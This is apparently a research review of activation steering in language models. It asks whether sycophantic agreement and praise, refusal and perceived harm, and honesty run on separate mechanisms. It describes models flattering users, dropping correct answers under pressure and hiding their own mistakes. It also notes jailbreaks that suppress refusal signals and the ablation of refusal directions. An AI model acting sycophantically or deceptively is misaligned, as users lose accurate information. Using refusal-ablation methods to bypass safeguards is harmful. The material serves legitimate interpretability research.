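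In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason for real variation between prompts. For each prompt, they define an axis running from the prompt's activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector lies partly along this axis and partly off it. When they shrank the off-axis part in Gemma-2B-IT, the concept needed a higher dose to appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They argue that the off-axis part helps steering on some prompts and hinders it on others, depending on a mixture of concepts that can't be determined from the activations. Consistent with this, prompts with similar axes did not need more similar doses (correlation −0.034).

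A second vector would add an off-axis part of its own, so it could strengthen the first vector on some prompts and weaken it on others. This extension is plausible, but Gao and colleagues tested only single vectors. Their proof rules out predicting the interaction from the axis and the steering vector alone, but the topic of a prompt or the way the user phrases a claim might still predict it.

Braun's work suggests comparing a steering vector's length with the typical length of the differences between paired examples it was averaged from, which takes little compute. These differences have similar lengths across datasets, but their averages differ widely in length because the differences partly cancel. For instance, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, while their average, (3, 0), has length 3. When a steering vector is much shorter than the typical difference, researchers should expect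 its effects to vary between prompts and plan to test more prompts.

### A checklist ordered by cost

The first four checks use scores that the experiment already has, the next two need only more judging, and the rest require new runs.

| Check | Result that points to an artefact or a hidden interaction |
|---|---|
| Calculate the contrast in percentages and log-odds, and look for a crossover | It vanishes or reverses on one scale, and neither vector's effect changes direction |
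| Compare the additive prediction with the ends of the scale | The prediction lies near or beyond a limit |
| Count damaged answers as all showing the behaviour, then as none showing it | The sign of the contrast changes |
| Compare the spread across prompts with random variation | The spread is too large, so the average may hide interactions |
| Score only the opening sentences | The contrast disappears |
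| Give the judge the four recombined replies | The scores show an interaction that the replies don't contain |
| Allow longer answers, or use a separate prompt for each trait | Both traits recover |
| Replace vector B with unrelated vectors of the same length | The contrast hardly changes |
| Reuse the unsteered rescaling factors on fixed text | The contrast disappears |
| Halve both doses in all four cells | The contrast falls to much less than a quarter |
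| Rebuild and inject both vectors at another layer | The contrast changes sign |

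## Testing whether sycophancy is one construct

A chatbot is sycophantic in the ordinary sense whether it accepts a user's wrong sum or calls the user brilliant. Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of whether one mechanism produces both behaviours. Other researchers have divided sycophancy differently and found anything from one shared direction to three distinct modes. None of these studies combined an agreement vector with a praise vector.

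### Crossing agreement with praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues define three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, while in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true. A reply can therefore show both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

The examples come from nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of simple statements about things like which country a city is in. The researchers varied whether the user's claim was true independently of whether the reply contained praise, so that praise would not contribute to the difference between the two kinds of agreement. They also included remarks that only look like praise, such as "perfectly adequate", and introduced the user as a maths professor, so that any praise for asking about 18 − 12 would be excessive.

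A model may also repeat a false claim because it doesn't know the right answer. To exclude these cases, the researchers first asked each question neutrally and kept it only if

$$\log p(y^{*}) - \log p(y^{(2)}) \ge 1$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the correct answer and $y^{(2)}$ is the most likely wrong one. A gap of 1 means the correct answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. The model also had to give the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 samples.

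### Two kinds of agreement, or agreement and truth

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99. It falls to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rises moderately from layer 35. The praise vector's cosine with either agreement vector stays below 0.2 in every layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, the vectors also distinguish the two kinds of agreement better in later layers. Early-layer vectors classified 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements correctly and nearly all the others as genuine agreement. Late-layer vectors classified 9,251 correctly.

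Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model starts with a general agreement signal and later represents sycophantic agreement separately from genuine agreement. But in their data, sycophantic agreement always repeats a false claim and genuine agreement always repeats a true one, so the separation could reflect whether the reply is true rather than whether it is sycophantic.

Suppose the activations have one axis for agreement, with strength $a$, and an unrelated axis for the truth of the reply, with strength $b$. A reply can agree or disagree and be true or false, which gives four equally common kinds. Subtracting the mean of the other three kinds from each kind of agreement gives

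$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a, -b), \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a, b), \qquad \cos = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If the early layers don't yet represent truth, $b$ is zero and the cosine is 1. When truth is half as strong as agreement, the cosine is 0.6, and when they are equally strong, it is 0. A strengthening truth signal could therefore produce the observed fall without any signal specific to sycophantic agreement. The later rise would mean that truth had weakened relative to agreement.

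The toy model also predicts selective steering, because adding $\mathbf{v}_{\text{syc}}$ pushes towards both agreement and falsehood. Both pushes favour repeating a false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement hardly changes. The model would then have two internal quantities, agreement and truth, rather than separate quantities for sycophantic and genuine agreement.

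Steering on neutral questions, where the user makes no claim, would help distinguish these explanations. If part of the sycophantic-agreement vector pushes the model towards falsehood, the model should give wrong answers to these questions too.

### How selective the steering is

The researchers added each vector to one layer at a time and summarised the results with a selectivity ratio. For layer $\ell$, it is

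$$s_\ell = \frac{|\Delta\text{Primary}_\ell|}{\max(\epsilon, |\Delta\text{Cross}_\ell|)}$$

The numerator is the self-effect, and $\Delta\text{Cross}_\ell$ is the largest cross-effect. The small constant $\epsilon$, for example 0.01, prevents division by zero.

Agreement steering in Qwen3-30B was much more selective than praise steering in Llama-3.1-8B. It moved its target by 16.6 points on average, with an average cross-effect of 1.0 points, a ratio of about 17 to 1. For praise steering in Llama, the averages were 38.8 and 7.9 points, or about 5 to 1. Yet the first version of the paper gave praise steering in Llama the highest mean ratio of the nine it reported, 36.8, probably because it averaged ratios. The average changes are the better guide, because one very small cross-effect can inflate a mean ratio. For example, if a vector moves its target by 40 points at each of two layers, and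 the largest cross-effects are 0.5 and 15 points, the ratios are 80 and 2.7. Their mean is 41, but the ratio of the average changes is only 5.2.

Floor and ceiling effects are a bigger problem. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with almost no false claims and almost all true ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single agreement mechanism would produce the same selective pattern, because strengthening it would mainly increase agreement with false claims and weakening it would mainly reduce agreement with true ones.

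A second test partly answers this objection. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 questions about common misconceptions. Before steering, the model agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time. The rate of genuine agreement was 6.2%.

| Vector and dose | Change in sycophantic agreement | Change in genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement, −32 | −4.5 points | −0.2 points |
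| Sycophantic agreement, +32 | +2.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Genuine agreement, −32 | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Genuine agreement, +32 | +0.9 points | +2.9 points |

The sycophantic-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by only 0.1 points, although genuine agreement had room to rise, since its own vector raised it by 2.9. This is the study's best evidence against a single agreement mechanism. But percentage points exaggerate the selectivity, because the same change in log-odds moves a behaviour with a 6% baseline by fewer points than one with a 50% baseline. The paper gives a ratio of 25.7 for the sycophantic-agreement vector, which falls to between roughly 5 and 7 in log-odds. The selectivity doesn't rule out the explanation based on agreement and truth, which predicts selectivity on any scale.

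The study also measured praise separately from agreement. The researchers had the model complete the phrase "you are" with one adjective, and a classifier scored the result as negative, neutral or positive. This keeps praise and agreement from crowding each other out of a reply, but it doesn't show what happens when a model can praise the user and endorse or correct the claim in the same reply.

### Removing the other behaviours before steering

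To check whether the behaviours share features, Vennemeyer and colleagues found the subspace spanned by each behaviour's vectors from all nine datasets, then removed that subspace from the activations. This is directional ablation along several directions at once. Removing a behaviour's own subspace reduced its detection to about chance. Removing another behaviour's subspace usually made little difference, except in the early layers, where removing the subspace for either kind of agreement affected detection of the other.

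The researchers then repeated the steering experiment. Before steering one behaviour, they removed the subspaces of the other two, and steering remained selective. This is closer to a combined intervention than ordinary steering is, because it can show whether vector A still works without B's signal. If the removal applies to the activations as well as the vector, the full comparison is

$$(y_{A,\,B\text{ removed}} - y_{0,\,B\text{ removed}}) - (y_A - y_0)$$

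This is an interaction contrast in which B is either removed or left alone, instead of left alone or strengthened. The study shows that A still works after B is removed, but doesn't report this contrast.

However, the paper calls the result of the removal a residual direction, which the researchers then use for steering. This suggests that they changed only the vector. If so, the test is equivalent to orthogonalising the vectors, and B's signal is still present in the activations. Even removing B from the activations would be a weak test for praise, because an unsteered model answering a sum has little praise to remove. Adding a praise vector would change much more.

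### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez and colleagues separated sycophantic agreement about facts from sycophantic agreement about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view and the assistant responds neutrally. In both, the user then objects with a phrase such as "That's not correct," and the model is sycophantic if it abandons its earlier position. They built a vector for each kind of sycophancy and tested both vectors on both kinds of conversation.

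| Model and conversation | Range with its own vector | Range with the other vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 68 points | 64 points |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 80 points | 82 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 22 points | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 59 points | 19 points |

Each number is the range of sycophancy rates across the doses. In Gemma, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and were nearly interchangeable. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked better on its own kind of conversation. Llama's result meets Shallice's stricter standard for a double dissociation, although each vector's effect on the other kind of conversation was far from zero.

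Gemma's vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy may be similar partly because its replies use similar wording. In the published examples, Gemma gives in on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." A classifier that used only the words of Gemma's replies identified sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost as well as probes trained on the activations. The probes had a larger advantage over the classifier in Llama. A vector for stock phrases of apology would transfer between conversations about facts and opinions even if different processes led to the apology in each.

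The study also contains the closest published equivalent to a dose grid for two sycophancy vectors. Baez and colleagues applied the factual and opinion vectors to Llama together, each with its own dose, and compared this with a single vector built from both kinds of example. The lowest rates of factual and opinion sycophancy were 9% and 7% with separate doses, and 11% and 14% with the single vector.

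Separate doses gave the researchers many more settings to choose from, so some improvement was likely even without distinct mechanisms. They wanted the lowest rate of sycophancy and didn't calculate whether one vector changed the other's effect. With the rate at every pair of doses, including doses of zero, anyone could calculate the interaction contrasts without running the model again.

### Losing agreement with true claims

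A vector that makes a model agree less with false claims may make it agree less with everything. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* by presenting Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic. For example, one user says cats are better pets than dogs, and another says the reverse. A model that agrees with both users is probably following the user, while one that agrees only with the first may favor cats.

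The steering vector was the mean activation before disagreeing replies minus the mean before agreeing ones. At a dose of 2, it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. Including a sixth factual topic, which had a lower baseline, raised the cut on factual topics to 20%.

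This result doesn't necessarily contradict the selectivity that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, because the two studies used different vectors. Buchan's vector contrasts agreement with disagreement and doesn't separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. In the toy model above, such a vector would lie along the agreement axis, with no truth component to preserve agreement with true claims.

The same vector still had a much larger effect on sycophantic agreement. The baselines were similar, so a ceiling effect can't easily explain the difference. In a test on some of the items, a random direction produced a difference of only 7 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real vector. However, agreement with either side of a matter of taste may be easier to overturn than agreement with a fact the model knows well, in which case one vector acting on one mechanism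 would produce different effects.

Buchan also argues that the model represents the two kinds of agreement in different subspaces, because the overlap between these subspaces was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the sycophantic examples were mostly about matters of taste, such as pets and drinks, while the factual ones were about subjects like vaccines and evolution. The random splits mixed these topics, so they should overlap more even if the model represents agreement in only one way. A fairer comparison would split the data by topic, with some sycophantic and some factual topics in each half.

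The results also depended on the prompt. The model agreed with both sides when the prompt described a casual conversation with a friend, but agreement on the same topics fell from 93% to 5% with a neutral prompt. At a dose of 1, steering reduced agreement with true claims by 3% with the friendly prompt and 30% with the neutral one. These figures come from only three factual topics, with ten answers each, but they show that the size of a side effect with one prompt doesn't reliably predict its size with another.

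### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish agreement from praise, Baez and colleagues divide agreement by subject, and Jain and colleagues divide sycophancy by whether the model agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A model could have separate mechanisms for agreement and praise while using the same agreement mechanism for facts, opinions and all three motives. Human ratings also leave the number of constructs unclear. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), three correlated factors fitted people's ratings of chatbot conversations better than one, but there was also evidence of a single overall construct.

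Jain and colleagues induced the modes by giving Gemma-2-9B a different persona for each. A linear probe identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that read only the replies chose the correct one of five conditions 57.8% of the time. The probe may partly have detected the persona instructions, which remain in the model's context. Without personas, probes still identified the mode with 96.7% accuracy, but the situations then contained different kinds of social pressure. The modes also shared a dominant direction and most of their attention machinery. The researchers did not test whether steering could turn one mode into another, so their results show that the modes have different representations but not that steering can control them separately.

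The examples used to build a vector also determine what "sycophancy" means in a study. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used replies at seven levels of sycophancy, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 4 on several attributes. Overt flattery rose by about 0.83 points per level, but conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15 and was highest at the fifth level. A vector built from the lowest and highest levels would mostly capture flattery. Belrose's theorem implies that it might still shift agreement if flattery and agreement occur together in the examples.

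Two vectors with a low cosine may still work through the same mechanism. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered models with vectors for the roles of sceptic, devil's advocate and judge. Other researchers had built these vectors without using examples of sycophancy, and their cosines with a purpose-built sycophancy vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. Yet on average, the role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the similarity there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

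Kelkar and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed correct on eight true and eight false claims when steered with the sceptic or judge vector. This may not conflict with Buchan's result, because Kelkar and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the right fact, whereas Buchan counted whether the model said it agreed. If a reply began by disagreeing with a true claim and then stated the right fact, Kelkar and colleagues would count it as correct and Buchan would count it as disagreement.

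Finally, the studies differ in when they read the activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues read them at the end of the reply, when the text already shows whether the model has agreed. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, read them just before the reply. In an early sample of 52 episodes from 13 questions, a difference-in-means vector seemed to predict whether the model would give in, with an AUROC of 0.81. On questions not used to build the vector, the AUROC fell to 0.53, about chance.

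With more data, the best results were 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B. The same procedure reached an AUROC of 1 when detecting whether the user had objected at all. These models are far smaller than those in the other studies, so either their size or the earlier reading position could explain the failure. Reading larger models at both positions would separate the two explanations.

### A full test of agreement and praise

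The missing experiment is a 2×2 design that crosses an agreement vector with a praise vector, in which every reply can contain both behaviours. The expected results differ depending on whether agreement and praise reflect one construct or two.

| Account | Agreement with false claims, both vectors | Praise, both vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Higher than with either vector alone, as if the dose had increased | Higher than with either vector alone |
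| Two independent mechanisms | The same as with the agreement vector alone | The same as with the praise vector alone |
| Shared early stage | Higher than with either vector alone after early injection; as for independent mechanisms after late injection | The same pattern as for agreement |
| Competition for space | Lower than with the agreement vector alone, but only in short replies | Lower than with the praise vector alone, but only in short replies |
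| Praise gates agreement | Higher or lower than with the agreement vector alone | The same as with the praise vector alone |

The existing results are evidence against a single mechanism for agreement and praise, because each vector mostly changes the behaviour it targets. They also give little support for a shared early stage, since the praise vector is nearly at right angles to both agreement vectors from the start. But single-vector results can't distinguish independence from a gate, in which praise strengthens or weakens agreement that is already present.

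The joint condition could also reveal a cross-effect hidden by a floor effect. Suppose the model endorses false claims 0.5% of the time, the praise vector adds 1 to the log-odds of endorsement, and the agreement vector adds 5. The praise vector alone raises the rate to only 1.3%, which looks like no effect. The agreement vector alone raises it to 43%, and both together raise it to 67%, so the praise vector adds 24 points when the agreement vector is present. The praise vector does affect agreement, but this isn't evidence of a gate because the interaction contrast is zero in log-odds.

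Better prompts would avoid the floor while keeping the knowledge filter. Aamir and Bin Adil had two models answer trivia questions, then had the user object. The models changed 42% and 43% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. Larger models may switch less often, but the experimenter could adjust the wording of the objection to get a moderate baseline. The prompts should also include true claims, to detect a general loss of agreement like the one Buchan found.

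The measure of praise should cover more than whether the model completes "you are" with a flattering adjective. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise concerns the outcome. If users show the model a short piece of work that contains a false claim, a judge can separately score the reply's praise for the work and its endorsement of the claim. Replies should be long enough to include both, and a one-sentence version can test whether praise and endorsement compete for space.

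## Testing refusal, perceived harmfulness and honesty

A chatbot may decline a request because it judged the request harmful or because it declines anything worded in a certain way. It can also give its real reason for declining or invent an excuse. A chatbot can therefore refuse without judging a request harmful or being honest, but this doesn't show that refusal, judgements of harm and honesty depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers have compared refusal with perceived harmfulness in some detail, and honesty with sycophancy less thoroughly.

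### Representational independence

Two refusal directions at right angles can still weaken each other in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$ examined,

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}_{\text{abl}(\boldsymbol{\mu})}, \boldsymbol{\lambda}) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}, \boldsymbol{\mu}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}_{\text{abl}(\boldsymbol{\lambda})}, \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

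Here $\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ in an ordinary run, and $\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}_{\text{abl}(\boldsymbol{\mu})}$ is the activation at the same layer when the researcher ablates $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ at that layer and every earlier one. If the activation at layer 15 has a cosine of 0.20 with $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ in an ordinary run and 0.12 when $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is ablated, the directions fail the test, even if they are at right angles.

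Ablating $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with every direction at right angles to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. If the removed part is a tenth as long as the activation, the cosine rises by only 0.5%. If it is half as long, the cosine rises by 15%, and dot products would be a better measure than cosines.

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for refusal directions that met this standard, penalising any change in the cosines on harmful instructions. They found several in each model, all independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each new direction controlled refusal less well than the last, but all did better than random vectors. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. Removing difference-in-means directions from several layers together did not increase the effect in this way, so the independent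 directions probably aren't copies of one signal.

The researchers describe the joint effects as additive, but a joint effect that grows with each added direction could also be sub-additive. Telling the two apart would require measuring the effect of each direction alone and computing an interaction contrast. The researchers also trained every direction on the same target replies, and acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. The result is good evidence that more than one internal signal can produce refusal, but it doesn't show that the signals correspond to different reasons for refusing.

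The same test would work for a refusal vector and an honesty vector, and it needs no judge because it uses only activations. But the two vectors could pass the test and still interact in their effect on behaviour, because a later step could combine two signals that don't affect each other's strength.

### How many dimensions refusal needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions increases to $t$ and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when ablating them. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

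One direction was enough for refusals triggered by safety training, which agrees with the original single-direction result of Arditi and colleagues. It doesn't contradict the finding of several independent directions, because one direction can be sufficient without being the only one that works. Wang and colleagues themselves found different directions with similar effects.

Even five directions, however, didn't reliably control refusals of harmless questions when the models were instructed to refuse everything. Ablation barely reduced these refusals in Llama, and it damaged the text in Qwen. Ablating the directions for safety refusal also did little to stop refusals under this instruction.

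This suggests that "refusal" covers at least two things, but the researchers computed the two sets of directions differently. They found the safety refusal directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the instructed refusal directions by comparing finished replies to the same harmless question. The instructed refusal directions may therefore describe the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. It is stronger evidence that the safety directions failed to suppress instructed refusal, because that result involves one set of directions and two behaviours. However, it is only half of a double dissociation, and an explicit instruction to refuse may simply be harder to override.

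### Judging harm and refusing

Researchers usually compute a refusal vector by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it accepts. Perceived harmfulness and refusal vary together in these examples, so the vector could represent either.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by also testing harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that end the user's turn. The activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other accepted requests at the second. They conclude that the model represents harmfulness at the earlier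 position and refusal at the later one.

Clustering alone could reflect the wording of the requests, so the researchers also steered. A harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one both made models refuse harmless requests, although their cosine in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed a question on which refusing and perceiving harm would lead to different answers. In their reply-inversion test, the prompt describes a request and asks whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Zhao and colleagues describe these typical results:

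| Request | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

If both directions acted on one quantity, adding either should have made the model more likely to say that a harmless request was harmful. Only the harmfulness direction had this effect. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" for both kinds of request.

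That pattern isn't conclusive, because the refusal direction may push the model towards the word "No", which often begins a refusal, and this push could hide an increase in perceived harm. The result for harmful requests shows that such a push exists. A reader of the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made a related objection, that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it seems to elicit words with a refusing meaning, which depend on the context. Using "A" and "B" as the answers, and swapping their meanings between prompts, would remove most of the problem.

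The test does provide good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects more than refusal, because steering with it changed the answer both ways, even against the tendency to produce refusal words. Some jailbreaks provide further evidence, because they lowered the refusal signal while the activations still indicated a harmful request. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for that purpose. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable harmfulness and refusal directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both, so the harmfulness signal may not always remain at full strength.

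Perceived harmfulness can affect refusal even though the two have separate directions. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for judging a request safe and deciding to answer it, and inferred that models treat the two as independent processes. But Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction causes refusals despite its low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. These results are better explained if perceived harm is one of several inputs to refusal.

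A 2×2 experiment could test whether perceived harm leads to refusal through the refusal signal. It would use harmless requests, so the answers would be harmless in every condition, and would vary whether the harmfulness vector is added and whether the refusal vector is subtracted. If perceived harm does work through the refusal signal, the model with both changes should call the requests harmful but answer them at close to its normal rate. If it still refuses, the harmfulness vector probably has another route to refusal.

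### Controlling a behaviour and explaining it

Even a perfectly selective vector may work through a process that the unsteered model doesn't use. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) examined this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. They looked for two kinds of circuits, which are sets of connections between parts of the model. They looked before the steering layer for a reconstruction circuit, which rebuilds the activation's component along the trait direction, and after that layer for a transmission circuit, which carries the effect of steering to the output.

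They measured how well a circuit works by keeping the normal activations on its connections and using altered ones everywhere else:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{altered})}{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{altered})}$$

$m$ is the quantity the circuit should reproduce, and the circuit counts as faithful if $F$ is at least 85%. For example, if $m$ is 10 normally, 0 with everything altered and 9 with only the circuit kept normal, $F$ is 90%.

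| Circuit | Connections | Share of candidates | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 0.27% | 98.8% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 4.1% | 87.1% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (prompt direction) | 16,451 | 6.3% | 101.3% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (reply direction) | 14,656 | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| Sycophancy, transmission (reply direction) | 2,998 | 4.3% | 91.6% |

Steering works through a fairly small circuit for both traits, but rebuilding the sycophancy directions takes far more of the model than rebuilding the refusal direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution against comparing the counts directly because they produced the altered runs differently. They removed the refusal direction throughout the model, but for sycophancy they replaced the component along the direction with its value from a run with a non-sycophantic instruction.

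A second result is better evidence of the difference. They disabled a set of connections that supports the refusal direction, then restored only the activation's component along that direction at one layer. This recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. For sycophancy, they measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer under a sycophantic instruction and under a non-sycophantic one. Replacing only the activation's component along the reply direction removed 29.7% of the difference in preference. Replacing everything else removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%.

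These three results, with zero for no replacement, make a 2×2 design. The interaction contrast is 80.8 − 48.5 − 29.7 = 2.6 points, so the direction and the rest of the activation contribute almost additively on this scale. The sycophancy vector therefore controls part of the instruction's effect, but less than a third of it. An interaction between this vector and an honesty vector might not hold for the rest of the instruction's effect.

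The study also contains a rare four-cell test of two steering vectors, although both are for sycophancy. One acts on the prompt at layer 15 and the other on the reply at layer 20. On 300 questions, the prompt vector closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, the reply vector closed 21.0%, and the pair closed 74.9%. Adding the two separate effects gives 75.5%, so the contrast is only −0.6 points. Bliss's model predicts 64.1%, so by that standard the vectors reinforce each other.

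A single, roughly linear mechanism could also produce these nearly additive effects, as in Henson's example. The vectors differ in their layers, the tokens they act on and how the researchers applied them.

In any steering experiment, researchers can check whether the interaction between two vectors reflects the model's normal processing. They replace one vector with an instruction that induces the same trait, then recalculate the contrast. If an honesty vector weakens the effect of a sycophancy vector but doesn't reduce sycophancy induced by an instruction, the interaction probably comes from the steering rather than from normal processing.

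### Honesty, accuracy and sycophancy

Honesty is different from accuracy, though the two are easily confused. A model is dishonest if it hides a product fault it has learned about, but only inaccurate if it repeats a popular myth because it has learned nothing better.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared sycophancy with accuracy. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, steering with a "truthful" direction from earlier research made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed the rate of abandoned answers. Steering against sycophancy reduced that rate and left first answers about as accurate as before. The directions had an average cosine of −0.22, and 32% of the top 32 attention heads for one were also in the top 32 for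 the other. (An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between tokens.)

This looks like a double dissociation, but the published rates for Gemma show that the sycophancy vector did more than stop the model from giving in. Second answers became 11 points more accurate. Multiplying first-answer accuracy by the share of correct answers that survived the challenge shows where the gain came from:

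| Model | Correct both times | Wrong at first, then correct | Total correct second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unsteered | 31.1% | 11.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, steered | 35.9% | 17.7% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 25.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steered | 38.4% | 10.9% | 49.3% |

In Gemma, more than half of the gain came from correcting answers that were wrong at first, which isn't resistance to pressure. In Llama, the whole gain came from keeping correct answers, so the Llama vector looks more selective for sycophancy. However, the published comparison with the truthful direction is for Gemma.

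*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism. In each of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads twice, once for sycophancy and once for factual lying, by how much their output changed between two kinds of prompt. A median of 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%.

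However, the sycophancy ranking compares users' wrong opinions with right ones, and the factual-lying ranking compares false statements with true ones. Heads that detect false claims would therefore rank highly in both, whether or not the model went on to agree or lie. Pandey's controls support this reading. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 top heads still overlapped when a different task involved judging correctness, but only 5 did when it didn't. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses a falsehood signal to resist a mistaken user, but weaker evidence that agreeing and lying are one construct.

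A better comparison for dishonesty uses prompts that tell the model to lie. In seven models, 25 to 74% of the top heads for this task were also top heads for sycophancy. This overlap is far more than chance, but in most of the models it is smaller than the overlap for true and false statements.

The same heads can also write different signals. When Pandey used opinions with no correct answer, many of the same heads were active, but they wrote in a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. This helps reconcile Pandey with Genadi and colleagues, who found limited overlap between directions. Two vectors can show a double dissociation even if many of the same components produce them.

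### What honesty vectors change

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built a vector closer to the ordinary meaning of honesty. In each of 50 scenarios, the model plays an agent that has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. An answer that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest. Each prompt has two versions, which differ only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

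In Llama-3.3-70B, the vector made replies to new scenarios more honest even though the prompt told the model to deceive. It also increased honesty on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict what they believe, and in a game where some players have to lie to win. These results suggest that the vector captures more than admissions of error. The researchers scored honesty, coherence and general ability, but didn't score refusal or sycophancy separately, so the vector's effects on those two are unknown.

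Adding the vector equally to every token damaged the model's general ability, so Herbster and colleagues developed two methods that steer only tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. One moves each of these tokens to a fixed target along the honesty direction. Like a learned gate, this method can change one vector's dose when the researcher adds another. For example, if the boundary is at 0 and the target is 4, the method doesn't change a token with a score of 1. But if a sycophancy vector lowers that score to −1, the method raises it by 5, so the honesty dose goes from 0 to 5.

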